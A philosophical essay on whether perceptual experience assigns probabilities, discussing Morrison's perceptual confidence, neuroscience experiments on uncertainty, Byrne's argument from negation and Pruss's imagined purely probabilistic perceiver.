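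The usual decision rule, "choose the most probable", does not fully explain the cube either. It selects neither orientation when the two are equally probable, and it doesn't explain why the cube keeps flipping. Morrison (2023), in *Third-personal evidence for perceptual confidence*, discusses a suggestion by Steven Gross and Jonathan Flombaum that could help. They propose that experiences may be samples from an unconscious probability distribution. If the distribution is evenly split, repeated sampling will produce each orientation about half the time. Each experience would then be outright, even though the series reflected the probabilities.

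### Strong and weak probabilistic perception

In *Is perception probabilistic?*, Dobromir Rahnev, Ned Block, Janneke Jehee and Rachel Denison try to establish what the scientific dispute is about. Jehee and Denison defend probabilistic perception, while Rahnev and Block are sceptics. Denison is also the critic who argued that experience does not assign confidence. Her two positions are consistent, because she and Jehee state that they are discussing perceptual processing, not conscious perception.

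Rahnev and Block offer two definitions:

- *Strong probabilistic perception*: for every response of the senses, the brain itself defines a probability distribution over possible states of the world, which include everything we can perceive.
- *Weak probabilistic perception*: for some particular set of stimuli, an experimenter can define a probability distribution on the basis of the organism's responses, and the organism's behaviour depends on more than a single summary of that distribution, such as its mean.

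To show how little the weak definition requires, they imagine a single-celled organism with two sensors. The first detects a chemical that a food gives off. The second detects another chemical, which happens to be more concentrated when the first sensor is more precise. The organism moves forward whenever the sum of the two readings exceeds a threshold. An experimenter could describe it as approaching food only when it is sure food is there, and its behaviour does depend on both the mean and the spread of a distribution the experimenter has defined. But the organism doesn't represent distances to food, let alone their probabilities.

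According to Rahnev and Block, all the existing evidence supports only weak probabilistic perception. They also doubt that the strong kind is possible, because people can learn to recognise new kinds of things, such as mobile phones. It is hard to believe that our ancestors' brains already gave some probability to the presence of a phone. But if the brain adds phones to its list of possibilities later, something other than a distribution over the old possibilities must determine when to add them. Rahnev and Block prefer the hypothesis that perception produces a best guess with an estimate of uncertainty attached. For example, you might represent a green apple, with one value for the uncertainty about its colour and another for the uncertainty about whether it is an apple.

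Rahnev and Block are right that the weak definition is too easy to satisfy, but the strong one requires more than Morrison needs. His view would be correct about the oval if your experience of it assigned probabilities to different elongations, which are easy to list because they are just a range of numbers. Rahnev and Block set aside positions between their two definitions because they know of nobody who holds one. One such position, that the brain itself assigns probabilities but only to a few features at a time, seems a natural reading of Morrison's examples.

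Jehee and Denison use a definition of this intermediate sort. In their view, neurons represent a probability distribution over some feature if the distribution can be calculated from their activity and later brain areas can use this information. They contrast this with relying on a rule of thumb, such as treating faint stripes as a sign that the brain's estimate of their orientation is unreliable. This rule would often work, but looking at the stripes for longer makes the estimate more reliable without making them less faint. Experiments can therefore, in principle, distinguish a brain that keeps track of its uncertainty from one that uses faintness as a substitute.

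### Best guesses and whole distributions

The best-known evidence that the brain keeps more than a best guess comes from a 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks. People judged the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel, and the experimenters made the visual display more or less noisy. The best way to combine two estimates is to give each a weight proportional to its reliability, which is 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Suppose that sight gives a height of 56 millimetres with a standard deviation of 1, and touch gives 52 with a standard deviation of 2. Their reliabilities are 1 and .25, so sight should get a weight of .8 and touch .2:

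.8 × 56 + .2 × 52 = 55.2 millimetres

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is lower than either sense achieves alone. If the visual display becomes noisier, touch should get more weight. Ernst and Banks found that people's judgements followed this pattern closely.

People could not do this if each sense supplied only a height, but they would not need a whole distribution. As the calculation shows, one number for the height and one for its reliability are enough. If the distribution is a bell curve, these two numbers determine its shape, so this kind of experiment cannot show whether the brain keeps the curve or just the numbers. Jehee and Denison accept this and conclude that their case requires evidence about distributions of other shapes. They cite studies in which people's judgements of orientation and speed seem to depend on priors that are not bell curves.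 They also concede that such information might stay within circuits that only perception uses, with later processes receiving just a summary.

In a 2020 study, Andrey Chetverikov and colleagues tested whether people can learn a distribution with two peaks. People searched displays for lines that stood out from many others, called distractors, whose orientations clustered around two values. After several such displays, the experimenters changed the targets. Since people learn to ignore orientations that distractors have had, a target with one of these orientations should be hard to find. Search was slowest when the two targets matched the two clusters, and people reported targets between the clusters sooner than targets at the peaks. If they had remembered only the average orientation, which lay between the clusters, targets there should have been the hardest to find.

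So people seem to learn more about the distractors than their average and spread. But they learn how a collection of lines varies, not how uncertain the orientation of any one line is. You could know that most adults in a crowd are either about 160 or about 180 centimetres tall and still see each person as having one definite height. The experiment makes it more plausible that the brain can store distributions with complex shapes, but it doesn't show that the brain stores one for each thing you see.

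In another 2020 study, Jiwon Yeon and Rahnev tested whether people retain information about alternatives they have seen but not chosen. In one experiment, people briefly saw an array of circles in four colours, with one colour more common than the others. On some trials they had to say which colour was the most common. On others they were told, after the array had vanished, that the answer was one of two colours.

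A calculation with invented numbers shows why the second kind of trial is informative. Suppose someone choosing among four colours is right 70 per cent of the time and picks each of the other three 10 per cent of the time. She then has to choose between the right colour and one wrong colour. If she has kept only her best guess, she will be right in the 70 per cent of cases where that guess is right. In another 20 per cent of cases her best guess is not on offer, so she has to pick at random and will be right half the time, which brings her total to 80 per cent. If she has also kept some record of how common the other colours looked, she can do better than chance in that 20 per cent of cases, and her total should be above 80 per cent.

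Yeon and Rahnev found that people did worse than they would have if they had kept all the information, and concluded that most of it is lost before people decide. Rahnev and colleagues call the evidence on this issue mixed, because this study suggests that only one interpretation is available and Chetverikov's suggests that several are. The two results are compatible, since people in the search task could learn the distribution from several displays, whereas people looking at the circles had to remember what they saw in a single glance.

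Rahnev and Block point out that neither outcome would settle whether the brain uses probabilities. The brain could keep several interpretations without giving any of them a probability. It could also store a probability distribution over a continuous feature as a mean, a variance and other measures of its shape, and then it might look as though only one interpretation were available.

### From visual cortex to experience

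These experiments measure behaviour, which comes after experience. A person might end up with a certain level of confidence because the experience assigned it, or because she worked it out later. Morrison thinks that recordings from the brain could help to decide between these explanations. He proposes what he calls a continuity argument:

1. The brain assigns some degree of confidence before an experience arises.
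2. The same degree of confidence is available after the experience.
3. The best explanation is that the experience assigned that degree of confidence too.

If information is present before and after experience, we should presume that it passed through experience. The reasoning is the same as when you tell a secret to one of two friends standing side by side, and a minute later the other repeats it to you. The second friend might have guessed it, but more likely the first one told her.

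The first premise requires more than that a scientist can calculate a degree of confidence from brain activity. The books in a library might contain all the data an economist needs to work out the cause of the Great Depression, although none of them states it. Similarly, neurons might carry data from which later brain areas could derive a probability, without themselves assigning one.

Because of this, Morrison puts limited weight on brain scans. In 2015 Ruben van Bergen, Jehee and colleagues scanned people looking at striped patterns and calculated a probability distribution over orientations from activity in their visual cortex. The width of this distribution predicted how people would respond, although the best guess did not change with the width. This is good evidence that behaviour depends on more than a best guess. But each data point in such a scan sums the activity of at least 10,000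 neurons, and information spread so widely may not be in a form the brain can easily use.

In a 2020 study, Edgar Walker and colleagues recorded directly from neurons. They showed two monkeys striped patterns at various tilts, in about 300,000 trials in total. Each pattern belonged to one of two categories. Tilts in the first category were mostly within 5 degrees of zero, and those in the second were more spread out. The monkeys looked at a blue or red dot to indicate the category.

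Suppose a pattern appears to be tilted by 7 degrees. If the monkey sees it clearly, the second category is the better answer. But if the pattern is faint, the true tilt could easily be 4 degrees, and since tilts like that are much more common in the first category, the first category may be the better answer. An ideal observer therefore assigns a wider range of apparent tilts to the first category when the pattern is harder to see, and the monkeys did the same.

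Walker and colleagues then trained an artificial neural network to estimate the monkeys' uncertainty from 96 neurons in V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. The estimate let them predict a monkey's choice in about 80 per cent of trials with faint patterns and about 90 per cent of trials with clear ones. The predictions were better than those of rival models that assumed the same uncertainty on every trial.

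V1 is so early in visual processing that its activity almost certainly precedes experience. But Morrison finds several gaps in the evidence for his first premise. One is that the neurons may only have been registering how faint the pattern was. Walker and colleagues could predict the monkeys' choices even among equally faint patterns, and Jehee and Denison conclude that faintness does not explain their behaviour. Morrison replies that a monkey's estimate of faintness can vary even when the faintness doesn't. He suggests varying the patterns' size, distance and duration, so that an estimate of faintness would not be enough to predict the choices.

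Even if the neurons represented uncertainty, it may not have been the kind Morrison's view requires. The network estimated a likelihood, which is how probable the neural response would be for each tilt. Morrison holds that experience assigns probabilities to the tilts themselves, which requires a posterior. It is also unclear how directly the information was available, because the network passed the signals through two layers of several hundred units each before producing an estimate.

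Two earlier experiments fill some of these gaps. In 2011 Christopher Fetsch and colleagues put monkeys on a moving platform in front of a screen of moving dots. The monkeys had to judge whether they were heading slightly left or right, using both sight and their sense of balance. In some trials 60 per cent of the dots moved together, and in others only 16 per cent did, which made vision less reliable. The activity of 108 neurons in an area next to the visual cortex already reflected how much weight the monkeys gave to each sense. This suggests that the brain had *used* an estimate of reliability by that stage. However, Morrison notes that this kind of calculation is hard to distinguish from some that do not involve probabilities. The experiment also did not test whether the monkeys could still use their estimates of reliability after the two senses had been combined.

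Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen tested for something like this in 2009. Their monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and could sometimes decline to answer and take a smaller but guaranteed reward of juice. The researchers recorded from about 70 neurons in LIP, a brain area that helps control eye movements. The activity of these neurons built up as the monkey watched the dots. When it stayed well below the level that usually led to a decision, the monkey tended to take the guaranteed juice, even if the dots were no harder to judge than on other trials.

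This strongly supports Morrison's second premise, because the monkeys could clearly act on their confidence. But LIP is so closely connected with action that its activity probably comes after experience. A later experiment from the same laboratory supports this suspicion. Monkeys saw a series of shapes, such as triangles and pentagons, each of which counted as evidence for looking at one target or the other, and activity in LIP built up in much the same way. Yet when you look at a triangle, you don't see how strongly it supports choosing the target on the left.

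Morrison answers that the dots are different. Sometimes the overall motion suddenly becomes obvious, sometimes you feel you are guessing, and some cases fall in between, so he thinks the uncertainty is already in how the dots look. He may be right, but his argument relies on introspection, and brain recordings were supposed to provide independent evidence.

Each premise is therefore best supported by a different experiment. Morrison thinks the evidence gives perceptual confidence intermediate rather than decisive support, and that a future experiment could combine the strengths of these three.

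### Getting around experience

Even if both premises were established, the conclusion might not follow. Perhaps your experience represents the striped pattern outright as tilted by 7 degrees and also as faint. Later processes could use the faintness to work out how reliable the represented tilt is. Morrison says it would be odd and inefficient for the brain to discard a probability and then reconstruct it from clues. He compares this to running a company in which everyone speaks in riddles.

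The comparison seems unfair. We have other reasons for seeing how faint, blurred or distant things are, so the brain would not need to do extra work to make these clues available. And if Morrison is right about the Necker cube, the brain does sometimes discard probabilities before experience, since the cube looks as if it definitely faces one way. Morrison suggests a better test. Reconstructing confidence from clues should introduce errors, so the more closely someone's eventual confidence matches the confidence in early visual areas, the less likely it is that the brain discarded the probabilities in between.

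The probabilities might instead bypass experience and influence behaviour by an unconscious route. Morrison objects that it should then be possible to damage one route and leave the other intact. Some people would see normally but have no idea how much to rely on what they saw. Others would have what he calls "probabilistic blindsight", with no relevant experience but an accurate sense of the probabilities. He knows of no documented case of either kind. This is some evidence against an unconscious route, although how much depends on how carefully people have looked. He makes the same objection to Gross and Flombaum's idea that experiences are samples from an unconscious distribution.

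Finally, the neural activity that gives rise to an experience might assign confidence even though the experience does not. Morrison thinks this would be arbitrary. If that activity represents a colour or a direction, so does the experience, and he sees no reason to treat confidence differently. But his argument assumes that an experience represents everything its neural basis represents. A defender of outright experience would probably deny this, and the recordings do not settle the question, because nobody knows exactly which activity gives rise to experience.

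### What confidence reports measure

Morrison proposes extending Walker's experiment by having the monkeys bet on their answers, to see whether the bets match the confidence in V1. Recent work on humans suggests that the results would need careful interpretation. People often take account of information that has nothing to do with how things look, such as which answer will earn them more. Some researchers have proposed using confidence reports to determine whether such information changes people's experience or only their decisions. But *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025) concludes that these reports do not always track changes in experience. A bet might therefore reveal how confident an animal is without revealing the confidence that was part of its experience.

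Ranjan, Moon and Goris (2026), in *Confidence in perceptual estimates reveals that sensory noise is doubly stochastic*, studied people's confidence in estimates, whereas in most earlier studies people chose between two categories. Sensory noise is doubly stochastic if neural responses vary randomly and the *amount* by which they vary is itself random. In that case, two glances at the same oval in the same light could differ in reliability. If people's confidence varies with these differences, they cannot be basing it only on how faint or blurred the oval really is. That would count against the idea that people reconstruct probabilities from clues, though perhaps not decisively, because the oval's apparent faintness might also vary from glance to glance.

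It is also an open question whether people's confidence is a probability. *Probability versus Evidence* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2026) compares two families of models for tasks with several possible answers. In one, people calculate posterior probabilities with Bayes' rule and base their confidence on them. In the other, their confidence comes directly from the strength of the evidence inside the visual system. If models of the second kind are correct, people's reports would be graded, but the grades would measure strength of evidence rather than probability.

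### When a degree is a probability

The same issue arises about experience. Even if the oval looks more likely to have some elongations than others, so that experience comes in degrees of some sort, those degrees need not be probabilities. Temperature and loudness also come in degrees, but they are not probabilities.

Mathematicians define probability in two stages. First, they specify a set of possibilities, such as all the elongations the oval could have, and a family of its subsets, one of which might be the elongations between 1.4 and 1.8. If the family includes that subset, it must also include the subset of all other elongations. If it includes two subsets, it must include their combination. Second, they assign a number to each subset in the family, and these numbers must obey the same three rules as ideal credences. For example, if two subsets have no members in common, their numbers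 must add up to the number for their combination.

Colombo and Fresco (2025), in *Why Perceptual Experiences Cannot Be Probabilistic*, argue that perceptual experiences do not satisfy the formal conditions that define the kind of probability Morrison's view requires. If they are right, the claim that your experience gives a probability of .55 to the figure's being Isaac is undefined, like the result of dividing by zero, rather than merely inaccurate. They conclude that perceptual confidence cannot be true. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed that some experiences feel uncertain.

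The requirement that the family be complete is an obvious place for experience to fall short. It corresponds to negation and disjunction: if "the oval's elongation is between 1.4 and 1.8" has a probability, so must "the oval's elongation is not between 1.4 and 1.8". But vision seems to lack negation. Byrne bases an argument on this:

1. Degrees of a mental state are probabilities only if the state would be defective when they broke the laws of probability.
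2. One of these laws is that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1.
3. If vision can represent a proposition, it cannot represent its negation.
4. Vision is not defective for that reason.
5. So degrees of visual experience, if there are any, are not probabilities.

In support of premise 3, Byrne mentions that a red thing can "pop out" from a display, so that you notice it at once, whereas things do not pop out by being *not* red. Premise 1 allows for human imperfection. If Oberon is .7 confident that the tomato is ripe and .4 confident that it isn't, his degrees of confidence add up to 1.1. They still count as credences, because he is making a mistake by having them.

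Morrison's earlier remark that perceptual confidences can be less than ideal does not answer Byrne, who agrees that credences can be imperfect. Byrne argues that lacking negation does not make a visual system an imperfect version of one that has it, just as having only two wheels does not make a bicycle an imperfect car.

Morrison also claims that in simple cases experience assigns confidence to both a possibility and its negation, for example that the figure is Isaac and that it is not, or that a dim light is on and that it is off. Byrne replies that not being Isaac fails the usual tests for being something we can perceive. The light is a more promising example, because darkness seems to have a look of its own. But confidence that something is absent may not come from perceiving its absence. In *Audiovisual congruency drives confidence in presence and absence*, people said whether a sight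 or sound had occurred and how sure they were, and they were more confident when they reported that nothing had occurred. In the study's model, people have evidence only for presence, and infer absence from the thought that they would have noticed a stimulus. If this is correct, people can be confident in a negation that their senses did not represent.

Morrison could give the stronger reply that even if experience cannot represent negation, the laws of probability still apply to it as long as it can represent incompatible alternatives. A tablecloth cannot be both crimson all over and scarlet all over, so the probabilities of these two possibilities must not add up to more than 1. An experience that gave .7 to each would break this rule, even if it could not represent the cloth as *not* crimson.

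Byrne could ask why giving .7 to each shade would be a defect. Perhaps the two numbers just measure how strongly each shade appears, on a scale with no fixed maximum. This question is more pressing because Morrison later says that confidence is only loosely connected to the laws of probability, and that ratios may matter most. On this account, an experience gives .75 to a sign's being blue because it gives three times as much confidence to its being blue as to its not being blue. But one can turn any positive quantities into numbers that add up to 1 by dividing each by their total, even quantities that are not probabilities, such as the brightnesses of three lamps.

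The degrees would be probabilities because of how we ought to use them. Suppose you took your experience of the cloth at face value and paid 70 pence for a bet that pays £1 if it is crimson, and another 70 pence for a bet that pays £1 if it is scarlet. You would have spent £1.40 and could win at most £1. A natural conclusion is that something was wrong with the experience that led you to do this. Byrne could answer that the mistake was yours, because you treated degrees of appearance as probabilities when you could have rescaled them first.

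## The purely probabilistic perceiver

Even if human experience never assigns probabilities, the experience of some other creature might. Pruss (2017), in *Probabilistic perception*, a short blog post, imagines animals whose visual systems do not simply deliver the presence of a dog. When an object comes into view, they deliver something like this:

- dog: .93
- coyote: .03
- wolf: .03
- deer: .01

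Unlike Morrison's examples, this one does not depend on how ovals or distant figures look to us.

### What the example includes

Pruss stipulates that the figures come from the creature's perceptual system, not from its thinking about an ordinary view of a dog. The creature treats the four animals as alternative hypotheses about one object, so it does not have a strong perception of a dog and three faint ones of other things. Its perception always works this way, even in good light.

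He leaves open what it is like to be the creature, and whether it is like anything. The probabilities might be rough, so that a dog is merely far likelier than the rest, and the creature might not notice that the alternatives exclude one another. It need not be able to think about its own credences.

A more important gap for the propositional view is that Pruss's description allows the creature to see outright that something brown and four-legged is ten metres away, and to be uncertain only about what kind of animal it is. A defender could then say that the creature's experience is this outright attitude, and that the four probabilities are a further response. A *purely* probabilistic perceiver must also have probabilities for the thing's colour, shape and distance, and for there being nothing there at all. This is simplest to imagine if the probabilities are assigned to whole scenes, such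 as one with a brown dog ten metres away and one with a grey coyote at twelve. The probability of "dog" is then the total for all the scenes in which the animal is a dog.

### Why a disjunction is not enough

A defender of the propositional view might say the creature has an outright experience with the content that the thing is a dog, a coyote, a wolf or a deer. Pruss allows that this may be true, but objects that it leaves out how much more probable the dog is. Swapping the probabilities of dog and coyote leaves the disjunction the same but may change what the creature should do.

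Suppose dogs share their food with the creature, coyotes and wolves bite it, and deer ignore it. Approaching is worth 10 if the animal is a dog, −20 if it is a coyote or a wolf, and 0 if it is a deer. Staying put is worth 0 whatever the animal is. The expected value of approaching is the sum of the values for each animal, weighted by the probability that the animal is of that kind.

| Dog, coyote, wolf, deer | Expected value of approaching | Better choice |
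|---|---|---|
| .93, .03, .03, .01 | 9.3 − .6 − .6 + 0 = 8.1 | approach |
| .03, .93, .03, .01 | .3 − 18.6 − .6 + 0 = −18.9 | stay put |
| .59, .20, .20, .01 | 5.9 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −2.1 | stay put |

The creature wants the same things and has the same background knowledge throughout, so only what it sees can give it a reason to approach in one case and stay put in another. If vision supplied only the disjunction, the creature would have no reason to act differently in the two cases.

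An outright best guess does a little better, because swapping the figures changes the guess from "dog" to "coyote". But when the figures are .59, .20, .20 and .01, the best guess is still "dog", and the creature should stay put. The full ranking of the alternatives is also the same as in Pruss's original list, so a creature that knew only the ranking could not tell a fairly safe approach from one with a 40 per cent chance of a bite.

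One could also keep the disjunction and explain the creature's choices by its background expectations, such as that most animals in the area are dogs. This would work if the probabilities depended only on those expectations. But the creature might see two animals in the same field a minute apart and get .93 for one and .59 for the other because of how they look.

### An argument from the creature

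Pruss does not set out an argument against the propositional view step by step, and his own conclusion is more cautious. But his example suggests this one:

1. There could be a creature whose perceptual system delivers only probabilities over alternatives.
2. The states that this system delivers are perceptual experiences.
3. These states are not outright attitudes to propositions.
4. The propositional view is a claim about perceptual experience as such, and so about every possible perceiver.
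5. So the propositional view is false.

The failure of the disjunction supports premise 3 but does not establish it, because the creature might have an outright attitude to a proposition about probabilities.

Bayesian models of vision make premise 1 plausible. If such a model stops before its decision rule, it outputs a list like Pruss's. Byrne includes the rule because of how humans see, but other creatures might see differently.

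Colombo and Fresco's objection that experience fails to meet the formal conditions for probability is also less worrying here. Four alternatives form only sixteen sets, counting the empty one, and we can find each set's number by adding the numbers of its members. "Dog or coyote" gets .96, and "not a dog" gets .07. We can stipulate that the creature's vision represents negations, even if human vision does not.

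The argument requires that the creature could be conscious of these probabilities, which is harder to be sure of. Siegel suspects that experience is not probabilistic, most fundamentally because it gives us information about our surroundings, whereas uncertainty is about our relationship to that information. If she is right about what experience is, this reason applies to every creature. But someone who thinks it will probably rain is thinking about the weather, not about her relationship to her evidence. The creature's experience could likewise be about the animal, even though the figure of .93 reflects how well the creature can see it.

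If Morrison is right about the oval, premise 1 is easy to accept, because we need only imagine someone to whom everything, even what she looks at directly, looks the way the oval looks at the edge of our vision. But then human experience of the oval is already a counterexample to the propositional view, and the creature is unnecessary. The creature is necessary only if human experience is always outright, in which case none of our own experiences shows that graded experience is possible.

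### Perception or sensation?

Heath White, in a comment on Pruss's post, describes such cases differently. If you see a vaguely canine shape in the distance, White says, you have a sensation, which is not a propositional attitude. The sensation *causes* three propositional attitudes, that it is a dog, that it is a wolf and that it is a coyote, with credences of perhaps .9, .05 and .05. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability whom Morrison quotes, said something similar about seeing colours by candlelight. He thought the best we could do was describe the degrees of belief that the experience produces, not the experience itself.

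White's description puts the probabilities in belief, which seems to contradict premise 2, but it does not help the propositional view. If the creature's perception is the sensation, it is not a propositional attitude, and if its perception consists of the attitudes that the sensation causes, it is graded. To save the view, a defender would have to deny that the creature perceives anything, or replace White's sensation with an outright experience of a canine-looking shape. People may well have such an experience when they look at distant animals, but a purely probabilistic perceiver does not.

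It would be odd to deny that the creature perceives. Suppose the probabilities its visual system assigns do not change with its beliefs. If it learns that there are no dogs on its island, its credence that the animal is a dog falls almost to 0, but its visual system still assigns .93 to dog, much as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. These probabilities are therefore not credences. The state that carries them is automatic, concerns the thing in view and can conflict with belief, and Morrison counts all three features as marks of perception. White could say that only the sensation and its tendency to cause a high credence persist. But if the sensation supports "dog" to a particular degree, and the creature can decide to discount it, it is hard to say how it differs from a perception with content.

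Some automatic sources of confidence are not perceptual. Morrison imagines a creature that is unaware of air pressure, but whose brain automatically makes it more confident of rain as the pressure falls. White's description fits this creature well, since the pressure affects it and produces a credence without the creature perceiving the pressure or the coming rain. Pruss's creature, by contrast, has an animal in view, and its probabilities would presumably change if it moved closer or walked around the animal.

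Byrne could reject premise 2 for a different reason. He thinks that perception helps animals find food, shelter and mates by giving them knowledge of their surroundings, and that a credence of .5 that a coin will land heads "never amounts to knowledge". If the same is true of a credence of .93, the creature's vision does not give it knowledge of what is in front of it. But its vision would still help it find food, as the decision about approaching shows. Byrne also accepts that people can know things about probabilities, so he should probably allow that the creature could know that the animal is *probably* a dog.

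A defender might also appeal to the traditional contrast between perception, memory and imagination, on which only perceptual experience presents a single way that things actually are now. The creature's state presents no single way. However, Siegel suggests revising the contrast to allow for butterflies and knuckleballs, so that an experience can be perceptual if it presents *candidates* for how things actually are now. The creature's four animals are such candidates, since it is neither remembering them nor imagining them as mere possibilities.

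### All perceivers or only us?

Premise 4 is true only if the propositional view is a claim about what perceiving consists in, and not just about how humans happen to perceive. For comparison, an imaginary animal that circulates its blood with a rotary pump is not a counterexample to a zoologist's claim that hearts pump blood by contracting, but it would be one if she claimed that circulating blood *consists in* contracting.

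Some philosophers do make claims this general. Siegel describes the standard picture of experience as a claim about all perceptual experiences. Byrne holds that all perception involves belief, "even perception as practiced by lizards and bees". But his main argument appeals to how evolution built on the perceptual systems of simpler animals. At most, it shows that perception on Earth is outright, which is no reason to expect the same of a creature with a different evolutionary history.

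Defenders could therefore restrict their view to humans, or to animals with perceptual systems like ours. But several of their arguments aren't specific to humans. Kalpokas, for example, argues that experience must have propositional content because it gives reasons for belief. The creature's vision also gives it reasons, so if his argument is sound, the creature's experience should have propositional content too. That experience could still be a graded attitude, like credence.

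The claim that perception is outright is easier to restrict, since most arguments for the propositional view presuppose it. But someone who restricts it can no longer say that perceiving *is* an outright attitude to a proposition. If humans and the creature both perceive, their states must be perceptual because of something else they share, such as a certain way of being in touch with their surroundings.

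### If there were such creatures

The mere possibility of the creature is compatible with the claim that all actual perceivers have outright experiences. If zoologists discovered a species of bird that perceived in this way, that claim would be false too. A story about such a creature could contain a hidden contradiction, but the discovery would remove any doubt about premise 1, because whatever exists must be possible.

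Siegel mentions a suggestion by Andy Clark that probabilistic experiences would guide decisions less well than outright ones, so evolution would not have selected them. In the example of the biting coyotes, the creature does better with probabilities than it would with a best guess. But it has to calculate more, and a real animal might not have the time. In any case, Clark's suggestion is a reason to doubt that such creatures exist, but not a reason to doubt that they are possible.

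It would be difficult to show that the birds were purely probabilistic perceivers. Suppose they approached when the figure for dog was .93 and stayed away when it was .59. They might have graded experiences, or they might see a dog outright both times and rely on a separate, unconscious estimate of how good their view was. Walker's monkeys raise the same problem.

### Are we such creatures?

Pruss also asks whether we are always like this. Ordinary perception of a dog might be a limiting case, in which vision assigns .999999 to "dog" and .000001 to "something weird", or assigns 1 to "dog". White replies that we are such creatures, though he describes the degrees as being in what we believe.

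Pruss says that, judging by how experience seems, the answer is no, but that this kind of evidence can mislead. An experience that assigned a probability of 1 would not feel hesitant, so Byrne's observation that nothing seems tentative about the tomato and the soap is what we should expect whether or not experience assigns probabilities. Morrison points out that full confidence is still a degree of confidence, so his view could technically be true even if every experience assigned full confidence, although he sets this version aside.

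It makes a difference whether the limit is 1 or slightly less. McDowell, in a passage that Byrne quotes, says that when you see something green in good conditions, your perceptual state "leaves no possibility that it is not green". A probability of 1 fits this description better than .999999. But it causes trouble if you adopt it as your credence and then update by Bayes' theorem. Let D be the proposition that the thing is a dog, and let E be any later evidence with a probability above 0. If P(D) = 1, then P(not-D) = 0, so P(E and not-D) = 0 as well, which means that P(E and D) = P(E). It follows that:

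P(D | E) = P(E and D) / P(E) = 1

If you had a credence of 1 that there was a dog in front of you, no evidence could change your mind, even if you walked up to it and found that it was made of cardboard. Byrne therefore considers a credence of 1 about one's surroundings too dogmatic. He adds that, judging by how people would bet, no ordinary person has a credence of 1 in anything.

If the initial probability of a dog were .999999, you could learn from your mistake. The odds of a dog would start at 999,999 to 1. If the feel of cardboard is ten million times more likely given something weird than given a dog, the odds fall to about 1 to 10, and the probability of a dog falls to about .09. But it is unclear what in your original experience would correspond to the remaining .000001. Siegel raises a similar difficulty for the view that perceptual confidence has no maximum, asking what would make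 the experience of seeing your own hand as you reach for a cup less than maximal. Introspection may be unable to confirm any answer, since it would be surprising if we could notice a difference of one in a million.

A probability of 1 is less troublesome if perceptual confidence is distinct from credence. Your visual system could assign 1 to "dog" at one glance and compute a new probability at the next, and your credence could always be slightly lower, because you know that vision is fallible. So ordinary seeing might still be a limiting case with a probability of 1. But this claim is interesting only if the same kind of state can also assign lower probabilities. If your confidence that the approaching figure is Isaac rises smoothly *within experience* until he is in front of you, it is natural to treat the close-up view as the top of a scale. There is no such scale if your experience instead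 switches between outright interpretations, as it does with the Necker cube.

Pruss does not claim to know whether we are purely probabilistic perceivers. He concludes that as long as we might be, we may need to be cautious about claiming that perception is a propositional attitude.

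## Where the probabilities belong: in the content, in the attitude, or in neither

Most philosophers classify credence as a propositional attitude even though it comes in degrees. A probabilistic perceiver might therefore have a propositional attitude too, despite Pruss's caution. It might have an attitude of degree .93 to the proposition that the animal is a dog, which would contradict only the propositional view's claim that the attitude is outright. Or it might have an outright attitude to a proposition about probabilities, in which case the whole propositional view could be true of it.

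### Four perceptions or one

On the simplest proposal, the creature has four separate perceptions, one of each animal, with strengths of .93, .03, .03 and .01. Pruss objects that this leaves out that the animals are alternatives. Logic does not rule out an animal that is both a dog and a coyote, but we know from experience that there are none.

The numbers do not supply what is missing. If the four possibilities were independent, the probability that none of the animals was there would be

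(1 − .93) × (1 − .03) × (1 − .03) × (1 − .01) ≈ .065

so the probability of at least one would be about .935. There would also be a probability of about .028 (.93 × .03) that both a dog and a coyote were there. If exactly one of the four is there, these figures should be 1 and 0. The same four strengths are compatible with both cases.

One could add more attitudes. For example, the creature's visual system could assign 0 to the animal's being both a dog and a coyote. As Morrison points out, assigning 0 to a possibility is different from not representing it. If you are anxiously waiting for Isaac and someone else opens the door, your experience might assign zero confidence to the person's being Isaac, but it probably doesn't represent your long-forgotten friend Deborah.

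Adding just one attitude would also work, full confidence that at least one of the four animals is there. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the expected number of kinds present is 1. If the number is never 0, it can never be 2 or more, because that would push the expected number above 1. But this works only if the probabilities are exact, and the creature's might be only approximate.

Pruss considers a different repair, in which the visual system assigns .93 to "only-dog", .03 to "only-coyote", and so on. These are logically exclusive, but he doubts that the creature has to see them as exclusive. The repair also requires negation, since "only a dog" means a dog and not a coyote, a wolf or a deer, and human vision may be unable to represent negation.

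Morrison lists three ways to build degrees of confidence into the attitude. Perceiving could be a three-place relation between a perceiver, a proposition and a degree. It could instead be a family of relations, one for each degree, such as perceiving-with-fifty-per-cent-confidence. Or it could be a single relation between the perceiver and many propositions, each with its own weight. He notes that some philosophers will regard these as different theories of experience, and others as different notations for the same theory.

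The single relation seems to fit Pruss's creature best. If you divide 100 votes among four candidates for one job, you treat the candidates as alternatives, even if the rule that only one can win isn't printed on the ballot paper. A creature that divides its confidence among four animals could likewise treat them as alternatives without representing that they exclude one another.

This view also suits the oval at the edge of your vision. If your confidence about its elongation forms a bell curve, any exact elongation has probability 0, so a list of exact elongations with their probabilities would contain only zeros. A single relation to the whole curve avoids this problem, but so would many graded attitudes to ranges of elongation.

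Pruss's objection therefore counts against having just four graded attitudes, but not against graded attitudes in general. The creature's state can be a propositional attitude in the way credence is, though it isn't an outright attitude.

### Propositions about probability

Putting the degrees in the content is more promising for a defender of the propositional view, but it is hard to find a suitable proposition. It can't be about objective chance. Morrison considers the content that there is a 50 per cent chance that a ball, which has stopped rolling, is 8 metres away. If the ball is 8 metres away, the chance is 100 per cent, and if it isn't, the chance is zero. A chance of 50 per cent would therefore entail that the ball neither is nor isn't 8 metres away. The same goes for the creature, because the animal in front of it already either is or isn't a dog. Intermediate chances make more sense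 for future events, such as a knuckleball's next swerve.

The content might instead be about the experience itself: *this experience assigns 93 per cent confidence to that animal's being a dog*. Morrison finds this more promising and compares it to Searle's view that when you see a ball, part of the content of your experience is that a ball is causing that experience. If experience can represent something that sophisticated, it may also be able to represent degrees of confidence, even if only people with the right training could put this into words.

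Byrne objects that such an experience would no longer present the animal as a dog, or even as likely to be one. It would be like hearing a weather forecaster report only how confident she is of rain. Her report could be true even if rain was very unlikely. Searle's proposed content at least includes the ball.

It is also unclear what the experience's confidence would consist in. If it is a graded attitude to the animal's being a dog, the degree is already in the attitude, and the content only represents it. If it is just a matter of having this content, the confidence that the experience represents is nothing more than that representation.

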